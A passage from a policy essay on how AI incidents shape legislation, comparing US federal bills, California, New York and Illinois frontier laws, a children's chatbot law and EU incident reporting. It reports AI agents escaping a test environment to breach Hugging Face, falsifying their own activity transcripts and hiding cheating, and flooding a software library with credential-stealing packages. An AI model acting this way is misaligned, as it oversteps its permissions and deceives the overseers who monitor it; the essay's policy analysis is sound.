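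Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that the United States could fall behind China if it slowed down and China did not. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. People who agreed on the facts of Three Mile Island also drew opposite lessons from it, and a near miss is easy to interpret in opposite ways.

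### Three proposals in December

By early December 2026, three serious proposals for a federal frontier AI law were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced some.

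| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, developer liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

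These proposals differ in how well they would deal with another Hugging Face breach. The MONITOR Act's main safeguard comes before a model's release, but OpenAI had not released the most capable model involved. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deploys a model even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is almost exactly Hugging Face's situation. Ohm and Hawley had argued for liability at a hearing about the breach two months earlier, so the breach could plausibly have influenced the bill's text. If so, it affected the content of legislation more after four months than after two days.

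The SAFE AI Act's most ambitious power probably has origins other than the breach. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That idea is part of a wider campaign, independent of the breach, to slow the automation of AI development.

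The draft would let the commerce secretary halt a model almost immediately, but its main weakness is that most other measures would not start for 18 months. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. As of early December, none of the three was law, and neither was the Kill Switch Act. The current Congress ends in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

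### Eight criteria for a warning shot

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that could make society act against a much larger danger, often by doing a smaller amount of harm. Both near misses and disasters can be warning shots. The term is more demanding than Birkland's "focusing event" because a successful warning shot has to lead to effective action as well as attention. In 2026 a group of writers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI proposed eight criteria for success. Applied to the breach, the criteria give roughly these results.

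| Criterion | What it asks | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could such an event plausibly happen? | Yes, it did |
| Timely | Would it come early enough for prevention? | Probably |
| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | Only weakly outside the industry |
| Sudden | Is there a single moment that people notice? | Yes |
| Unexpected | Does it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Yes for many legislators, less for specialists |
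| Attribution | Do people believe that AI caused it? | Yes, OpenAI said so |
| Backlash | Does it create hostility to further AI development? | Partly |
| Response availability | Is a legitimate policy ready, with well-placed supporters? | Yes, several |

The breach is a strong focusing event mainly because it was traced to AI. The developer identified its own models as the source within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure. An AI-assisted pandemic would kill far more people, but investigators might never establish that a model had helped, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19.

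The Hugging Face breach is weakest on visceral force. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline and American drivers queued for petrol. The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The breach is closer to the Ukrainian cases, since most people had never heard of Hugging Face and noticed no disruption.

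Backlash is harder to judge because a cyberattack also creates demand for better defences, including ones that use AI. Both reactions appeared at the September hearing. Hawley wanted to make developers pay. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. His requests make sense, but Congress could grant all of them without slowing AI development.

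The last two criteria also differ in kind from suddenness and attribution, which describe the event. Backlash is partly a result of the event, so anyone who says that a warning shot failed because it produced too little backlash comes close to circular reasoning, which is also a problem for Birkland's theory. The availability of a response depends on the policy stream and hardly at all on the event, so the framework's proponents leave it out when they grade possible warning shots.

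They conclude that an adequate warning shot may well never come, and that governments should act without waiting for one. The breach gives their pessimism some support. It met most of the criteria and legislators had bills ready, but more than four months later none had become law. Four months is a short time for Congress, though, and even the popular TAKE IT DOWN Act took much longer.

### The case that no disaster is needed

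Others who fear an AI catastrophe are more hopeful about action without a disaster. They argue that concern has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without any mass casualties. Job losses could also turn voters against AI. They think most people are not paying attention, and that a harmless breach or a well-publicised statement may be enough to get their attention.

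They also think comparisons with Chernobyl or September 11 are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for an ordinary disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI failure could kill everyone, including the politicians, and if they understood this they would treat it like the threat of war. The preferred comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had set one off.

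The events of 2026 provide some evidence for this view. Mythos changed the White House's policy without harming anyone. A statement can also prompt a bill. In a July statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track how far AI systems improve themselves, "responds directly" to the statement.

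One objection is that people's beliefs about danger are largely emotional, so a logical demonstration that politicians are at risk may not persuade them. Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that governments understood the bomb early and first responded by racing to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms. Peters and Ernst had the same worry about China, and they already accepted that AI was dangerous.

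## What it means for a law to reach beyond its incident

Adam's Law bears one boy's name, but it also regulates advertising, privacy and discrimination. The TAKE IT DOWN Act followed a few schoolgirls' cases and covers nothing except intimate images. To judge whether laws like these lead towards the governance of catastrophic risk, we need a way to measure reach, meaning how far a law extends beyond the harm that prompted it. Four tests apply to a law's text:

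- Systems: does it cover other kinds of AI system than the one in the incident?
- Harms: does it cover other kinds of harm?
- Timing: does it impose duties that apply before harm occurs, such as risk assessment, testing or audits?
- Institutions: does it create a body or a reporting channel that the state could use for other risks?

A law can also have political reach if the people who backed it go on to back a law on frontier AI. This needs separate evidence, because a law's scope is not a reliable guide to whether its supporters want another law or still have the energy to pursue one.

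The table applies the four tests to four measures that followed small incidents and, for comparison, to the three American frontier laws. The scores are judgements, and some were close calls.

| Measure | Systems | Harms | Duties before harm | Institution usable for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | Narrow: cloned voices in phone calls | Medium: any call without consent | No, apart from obtaining consent | No: existing regulator |
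| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Medium: any image tool, and real images | Narrow: intimate images | No | No: channel for removal requests only |
| SB 243 | Narrow: companion chatbots | Narrow: mainly self-harm and sexual content | Partly: crisis protocol | Partly: reports to a suicide-prevention office |
| Adam's Law | Narrow: companion chatbots | Medium: most serious harms to child users | Yes: risk assessment, mitigation, audits | Partly: complaints channel, work for auditors |
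| SB 53 (California) | Narrow: the largest models, in any use | Narrow: catastrophic risk | Yes: safety framework, risk summaries | Yes: emergency office receives reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Yes: safety framework | Yes: new oversight office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Yes: safety framework, yearly audits | Yes: emergency agency receives reports |

The frontier laws are broader in some respects, but they cover few models and few harms. A small company's companion chatbot comes under Adam's Law and none of the three. The FCC ruling followed an election trick, but its consent rule applies equally to a scammer who imitates a grandson in trouble.

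Adam's Law is arguably more demanding than SB 53 on timing. It requires a chatbot company to assess specified harms before release and take measures against the risks it finds, while SB 53 mostly requires a frontier developer in California to publish its own plan and follow it.

Audit requirements have a similar history in bills on children's chatbots and bills on frontier models. California legislators removed independent audits from both SB 243 and SB 53 in 2025. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. Audits returned in 2026 in Adam's Law and the Illinois law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the first version of AB 1064, the children's bill that Newsom vetoed, also required periodic audits, along with impact assessments before and after release and an incident reporting system. Specialists evidently already had these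 tools and used them in both kinds of bill, so a resemblance between two laws is weak evidence that one led to the other.

### Three state laws on one template

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by METR (2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

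A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages these risks and how it uses national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law protects employees who report such dangers. It does not set safety standards, so a company could comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

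New York and Illinois adopted much the same text. In its summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a common regulatory model for the states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
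| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The figure for the New York fine comes from *New York RAISE Act*, published by the trade outlet The Paypers in November 2026, and the figures for the Illinois fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. For a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Under Adam's Law, an intentional violation affecting 67 children could cost slightly more than the largest single fine under SB 53.

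Illinois's audit requirement is the most substantial addition to the template. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and must publish a redacted report. It must also keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections that most comparable frameworks include, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

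Both California and Illinois left room for Congress to legislate. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must list any federal rules that are at least as strict, so that a company can meet the state's requirements by following those rules.

### A frontier law without an incident

SB 53 began with Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. SB 1047 was a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. When he announced the veto, he also asked experts to study frontier models and help develop workable safeguards (Governor of California, 2024).

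State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the experts had reported. The experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Wiener amended his bill in July to match. Governor Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and wrote in his *SB 53 Signing Message* that the law built on the experts' work.

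No incident appears in this sequence. Kingdon's policy stream explains most of it, because specialists had refined a solution and Newsom, who had vetoed a stronger version, had publicly committed to finding another. The first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may have made him more willing to sign AI bills in general. But he signed SB 53, the frontier law, two weeks before SB 243, the chatbot law, which counts against the view that small incidents are a first step toward frontier law.

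The other two laws did not originate in an incident either. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the Raines sued OpenAI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Anthropic announced Mythos earlier that spring, which may have helped the Illinois bill pass, but the template was already more than six months old.

### Adam Raine's death under SB 53

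Adam Raine died in April 2025, too early for SB 53 to apply. If an identical death had occurred in 2026, OpenAI would easily have been large enough to come under the law. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4o, the model behind the conversations in the Raines' lawsuit, so it is uncertain whether the model passes the 10²⁶ threshold. This example assumes that it does.

One death is far below the 50 that the definition of catastrophic risk requires. Even if a faulty update to ChatGPT led to 60 suicides, they would meet the definition only if the model had contributed in one of the listed ways. These include helping with a weapon and evading control, neither of which describes a chatbot encouraging a user to die. The closest item is unsupervised conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it, but California law treats encouraging a suicide as a separate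 crime, which is not on the list. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), which could rule out part of what the Raines allege about the advice their son received.

The incident-reporting rules have a lower threshold for stolen weights and loss of control, where one death or injury is enough. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model that broke the company's safety rules. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so the argument isn't absurd, but few people would use the phrase for a product its maker could switch off at any moment.

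SB 53 would therefore not have required OpenAI to assess this danger in advance or to report the death afterwards. An employee who warned the state about the danger could not have relied on the law's protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, and would have needed California's general whistleblower law instead.

### The Hugging Face breach under Adam's Law

Conversely, Adam's Law would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. It applies when a company makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working through a hacking test, not serving as companions. The statute, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces in full, counts only harms caused by a child's use of a chatbot, and no child was involved. It also exempts chatbots that an organisation provides only to its own staff for work, so internal use would be excluded even if the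 agents had counted as companion chatbots.

OpenAI released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. If the company put such a model into a chatbot for teenagers after July 2027, it would have to assess the risks to child users. It would not have to mention that the model had escaped from a test environment, unless the escape endangered those users. The attorney general's complaints channel, due by January 2028, will take only complaints about companion chatbots.

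As worded, neither law would have applied to the other's incident. They do overlap in their arrangements for auditors. Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section. One sets standards for auditors' independence and competence. The other omits those standards and takes effect if a separate bill, AB 1405, becomes law by 1 January 2027. Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan authored AB 1405 and co-authored Adam's Law with two others.

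So auditors of children's chatbots should come under the same rules as auditors for other AI laws. After a series of incidents with rogue agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of AB 1405 and of SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Adam's Law did not create the register, but it will give auditors regular paid work, so a state that later wants audits of frontier models will find more auditors in business. This is the strongest example of institutional reach among the incident-driven laws in the table, though it is still a forecast because the first chatbot audits are not due until 2029.

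### The breach under the frontier laws

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois exist for roughly this kind of event, but all three may not cover the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual injury, death or enormous damage, and the breach caused none of these. Only the fourth category, deception, could apply, and it has three conditions.

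One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this might have happened, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It has since emerged that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, and METR's president told the Senate that they had tried to conceal their cheating.

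The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. It probably did, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability inside a closed environment, not whether they would deceive the company.

The last and hardest condition is that the incident must have happened in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any gain in capability raises the possible scale of harm a little, but a breach with no injuries and limited cost falls far short of 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must resolve these questions before it knows whether to file a report, even though reports are meant to help people resolve them.

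An earlier draft of SB 53 might have avoided the difficulty. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm" in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The change removed most near misses from the reporting rules, and the most important near miss so far happened ten months later.

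Even a mandatory report might not have helped much. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with a set of proposed amendments to SB 53, explains that a report needs little more than a "short and plain" description of the incident, its date, the company's reasons for considering it reportable, and a note of any internal use. California's emergency office has no specific power to demand a technical investigation. The Institute also questions the computing threshold, because the internal model most responsible for the breach may have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, in which case SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. More efficient training methods will make such cases more common.

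### European reporting rules

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI warns against concluding that the European rule works better, because whether the rule applies to the breach depends on several debatable readings.

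The Act's definition covers an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical things. European legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

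The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither document binds a court. Their examples include a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

It also matters whether a model was on the European market. The internal model was not, and OpenAI said it never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the breach within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything.

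OpenAI's handling of other incidents shows how much room this leaves. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The European definition covers even a single death, including one the model led to only indirectly. If a teenager in Europe died after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and investigators accepted that the conversations contributed, the death would fit the wording better than the Hugging Face breach does. Causation would be fiercely disputed, as it is in the American lawsuits. But the European rule could in principle send a chatbot death and a rogue-agent attack to the same office, which none of the American laws in the table would do.

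### Incidents and the revision of SB 53

Incidents prompted the effort to rewrite SB 53, though not the original law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom told agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluations, a means of shutting models down, and reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Parts of this came from the bill he had vetoed two years before. He was responding to several escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and to public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, so the Hugging Face breach only partly explains the order.

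The Institute for Law & AI wrote its amendments for this review. It wants companies to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model bypassing its developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed. The duty would cover the developer's models of any size, including unreleased ones. California's emergency office could add new categories of reportable events without waiting for the legislature, compel records and testimony, and warn other companies with the same weakness.

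The agencies' November recommendations go beyond reporting. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for AI companies, order a shutdown in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them, and that Newsom planned an order in the second week of December to prepare agencies for laws that had not yet passed. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor, has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on".

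If these bills pass, California will have a frontier law that incidents shaped. But those incidents were of the relevant kind, because models acted outside their developers' control. The reviewers were not extending a rule about chatbots or deepfakes.

### Political reach

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows why a law's political reach should be considered separately from the reach of its text. Its wording has almost no reach towards catastrophic risk. Within weeks of the president's signature, its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, led the Senate's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. His work for Elliston Berry did not make him an ally of frontier AI law.

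Other politicians support both kinds of law, but they often took up frontier models before children's safety, which doesn't fit the theory. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's 2026 chatbot law, had sponsored the RAISE Act the year before. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act after hearing from bereaved parents, but they had proposed licences for developers of advanced AI in September 2023, before any of the American deaths discussed here. In each case, the politicians already cared about frontier models when they took up children's safety, so the deaths can't explain their earlier commitment.

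The same is true of some campaign groups. Encode AI, a youth-led organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, supported the draft of Adam's Law, while the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it, according to a California Senate committee analysis. At least on this bill, a group from the frontier campaign was more willing to accept the text than a specialist in children's rights, so a single coalition does not seem to have moved from one cause to the next.

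Bauer-Kahan is a better candidate, because her work covers both children's chatbots (AB 1064) and general rules for AI auditors (AB 1405). But she was writing both bills in the same legislative session, so it is hard to say which interest came first.

A legislator or group with no record on frontier AI would be convincing evidence of political reach if they worked on a chatbot or deepfake law, then used the experience, contacts or public support from it to back a frontier law. A near-unanimous vote, such as the 39–0 Senate vote for Adam's Law, is little evidence of reach because the supporters include people who agree on almost nothing else in AI policy.

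## The argument that small incidents narrow attention

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that the politics of deepfakes and chatbots sets their cause back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed work on the ones that would. The complaint appears in a comment under *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes the opposite view. Applied to legislation, the argument has four steps:

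1. Legislators have little time and can pass only a few bills on any subject.
2. An incident leads them to define the problem with AI as the kind of harm that the incident did.
3. Passing a law against that harm satisfies the public's demand for action on AI.
4. Proposals on catastrophic risk therefore lose time and support that they would otherwise have had.

The argument's conclusion is about what would have happened without the incident, so a list of failed frontier bills can't establish it. The argument needs the same three tests that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies to the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The tests are whether each supposed effect occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether the effect then distracted anyone. Investment in AI did rise while people were discussing extinction, for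 example, but the release of ChatGPT probably explains both.

### Two legislative sessions in California

California in 2024 looks like an example of crowding out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 18 AI bills that September, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. He signed three on election deepfakes on 17 September and three on sexual deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content two days later. On 29 September he vetoed SB 1047, the year's main bill on catastrophic risk. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) cited "over a dozen bills regulating specific,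 known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

But a shortage of legislative time can't explain the veto, because the legislature had already passed both kinds of bill, as Nguyễn (2024) reported in *California lawmakers pass bills to ban deepfakes and set safety measures*. The governor also decides on each bill separately, so signing 18 didn't stop him from signing another.

Newsom said he objected to the bill's design. It covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He asked experts for workable safeguards and told state agencies that day to widen their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*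 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

A governor's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, blames SB 1047's failure on organised opposition and bad timing, an explanation that doesn't depend on deepfakes either. Smaller technology companies and academics who favour open-source software kept fighting the bill even after its supporters made substantial concessions. A law against a future danger also imposes paperwork immediately but brings no noticeable benefit in the near term. Deepfake bills don't have this timing problem, because deepfakes already have victims.

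The next session is hard to reconcile with crowding out. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a frontier law, SB 53, and a chatbot law, SB 243, but vetoed the stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064. Over the two years he rejected one strict bill on catastrophic risk and one on children, and signed milder bills on both subjects. How much a bill demanded of companies seems to predict his decisions better than the kind of harm it addressed.

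Two sessions under one governor are a small sample. Work on deepfakes and chatbots may also have taken time that legislators would otherwise have spent strengthening SB 53, although there is no sign of this in the bill's history.

Time is much scarcer in Congress, but even there deepfake bills have hardly delayed frontier bills. The DEFIANCE Act took up only minutes in the Senate. A crowded calendar can also stall bills on small harms, and the Act still has not had a vote in the House.

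Research on climate policy suggests that scarcity may matter more after large disasters. In *Defocusing Disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built a model in which a disaster makes people more aware of climate risk but also destroys output and forces governments to spend money on rebuilding. Under some conditions in the model, more extreme disasters make policies to cut emissions less likely. The result is theoretical, and its main mechanism barely applies to a robocall, which leaves nothing to rebuild. It would apply more to an AI disaster that wrecked a power grid. For people who expect a catastrophe to produce good legislation, this effect is probably a greater concern than deepfakes.

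### What privacy law suggests about definitions

American privacy law offers the best historical support for the idea that an incident determines how lawmakers define a problem. In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly newspaper published a list of films his household had rented. The list was innocuous, but its publication alarmed members of Congress, who also rented films. The following year they passed the Video Privacy Protection Act, which generally forbids video rental businesses to disclose, without a customer's consent, what the customer has rented or bought. The act did not cover medical records, and most doctors and hospitals did not have to follow federal privacy rules for those until 2003.

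In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles. He had hired a private investigator, who obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994. The act limited the release of personal details from state motor vehicle records to 14 permitted uses, but it did not restrict the many other ways of buying a stranger's address.

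Both statutes are about as narrow as the incidents behind them, and the United States still has no general federal privacy law. Someone who fears the same outcome for AI could point out that each statute removed a shocking example from the case for a general law. After 1988, for example, advocates could no longer tell Congress that a video shop was free to publish a judge's rentals.

But the history fits other explanations at least as well. Congress was already legislating on privacy one kind of record at a time, covering credit files in 1970, federal agencies' records in 1974 and cable subscribers' records in 1984, so its response to the Bork episode followed an established habit. The sponsors of the 1988 bill also looked beyond the incident, and their original version protected library records. The Senate committee dropped that part because it could not settle how the rules should apply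 to law enforcement.

More recent general privacy bills have failed for reasons that have little to do with the 1988 video privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. It never reached a vote of the full House, mainly because of disputes over whether it should override stronger state laws and how freely individuals could sue. Narrow wording can also cover more than it seems to. The 1988 Act covers video cassettes and "similar audio visual materials", and courts have applied it to streaming services that did not exist when Congress wrote it.

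Earlier AI laws followed the same pattern. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits high-profile incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with driving several policy changes. Its examples include an Illinois law on the use of AI to assess video job interviews and a California law that requires some bots to identify themselves. Both laws are narrow, but Illinois and California are also two of the three states that later enacted frontier AI laws, so the narrow definitions did not stop them from adopting others.

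There is better evidence that concrete harms attract attention more easily. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which any story about an AI harm raised readers' concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did, because readers found them more vivid. A catastrophe that has not happened has no identifiable victim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. These findings explain why a bill about a dead teenager attracts attention more easily than a bill about bioweapons, but they don't show that the first bill makes anyone care less about the second.

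A harmful event does not automatically make people care more about the wider problem behind it. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), the storm did not change people's views on climate change or their intention to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policies. This fits poorly with both the expectation that small AI incidents will raise concern about larger AI risks and the argument that they will crowd it out, since concern about climate change neither rose nor fell.

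Whether a small incident narrows attention also depends on the kind of incident. If legislators define AI risk by the last thing that went wrong, the Hugging Face breach should lead them to define it as models escaping their developers' control, which is the definition people worried about catastrophe want. So even if the premise is true, it supports the argument for deepfakes and chatbot deaths but not for every small incident.

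### Whether a law satisfies the demand for action

The idea that public attention runs out comes largely from Anthony Downs, an American economist who described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using environmental policy as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. In the first, a problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, people discover it with alarm and are very enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, they realise what real progress would cost. Their interest gradually declines in the fourth, and by the fifth, the "post-problem" stage, other subjects have replaced the issue.

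On this view, a modest law passed when public alarm is highest could be the only AI law the public ever gets. Voters would see that the government had done something about AI and turn to other issues before anyone brought up catastrophic risk.

Downs did not say clearly whether governments act before or after people realise the costs. Peters and Hogwood point out that the order matters a great deal, because a law passed early may create agencies and programmes that outlast public interest. They tested the cycle on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Downs had expected problems that went through the cycle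 to keep more attention than undiscovered ones.

The 66 per cent is probably somewhat inflated, since the study's "1930s" cover less than seven years and its "1970s" run until mid-1982. A larger problem is that the study compared activity within broad areas such as welfare and defence. Its result suggests that a government that has acted on AI will probably do so again, but every later action could be about chatbots. Californian campaigners, clearly not satisfied with SB 243, came back with a stricter chatbot proposal within three months of that law.

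Experiments on climate policy give the satisfied-demand premise its best support. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants could support a carbon tax, a costly but effective way to cut emissions, and some could also choose a "nudge" that would put households on green energy unless they opted out. In one experiment, about 70 per cent supported the tax when it was the only option, but far fewer supported it, alone or with the nudge, when the nudge was available. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply.

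If voters think of "AI safety" as one problem, a small law on chatbots could offer the same false hope of a cheap solution to all of it. But the tax and the nudge were two ways of cutting the same emissions, while a crisis-line requirement and a duty to plan for bioweapons deal with different harms, so voters have less reason to treat one as a replacement for the other. When the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve, and played down the cost of the tax, support for the tax recovered without any loss of support for the nudge. This suggests that supporters of a frontier law can safely back a chatbot law if they are frank about how little it does for catastrophic risk.

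Other studies suggest the opposite. In a preregistered experiment reported in *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives*, Pralle and Thorson (2026) showed participants a short news video about either the success or the failure of a public policy. Both kinds of video made the issue seem more important. If people stopped caring about a problem once it was solved, the success stories should have made the issue seem less important. The failure stories also made viewers more cynical about the government's ability to deal with the issue, so campaigners who call every small law worthless may be harming their next proposal.

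Support for one measure can spread to similar ones. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support* reports a survey of the same people before and after English shops had to charge for plastic bags. People who came to support the charge more also tended to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and excessive packaging. The survey found no such pattern for a higher fuel tax. The pattern is a correlation, and it would also appear if people were becoming more environmentally minded for other reasons. If it carries over to AI, a deepfake law might increase support for a chatbot law but not for a frontier AI law.

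### Numbness and a limited supply of worry

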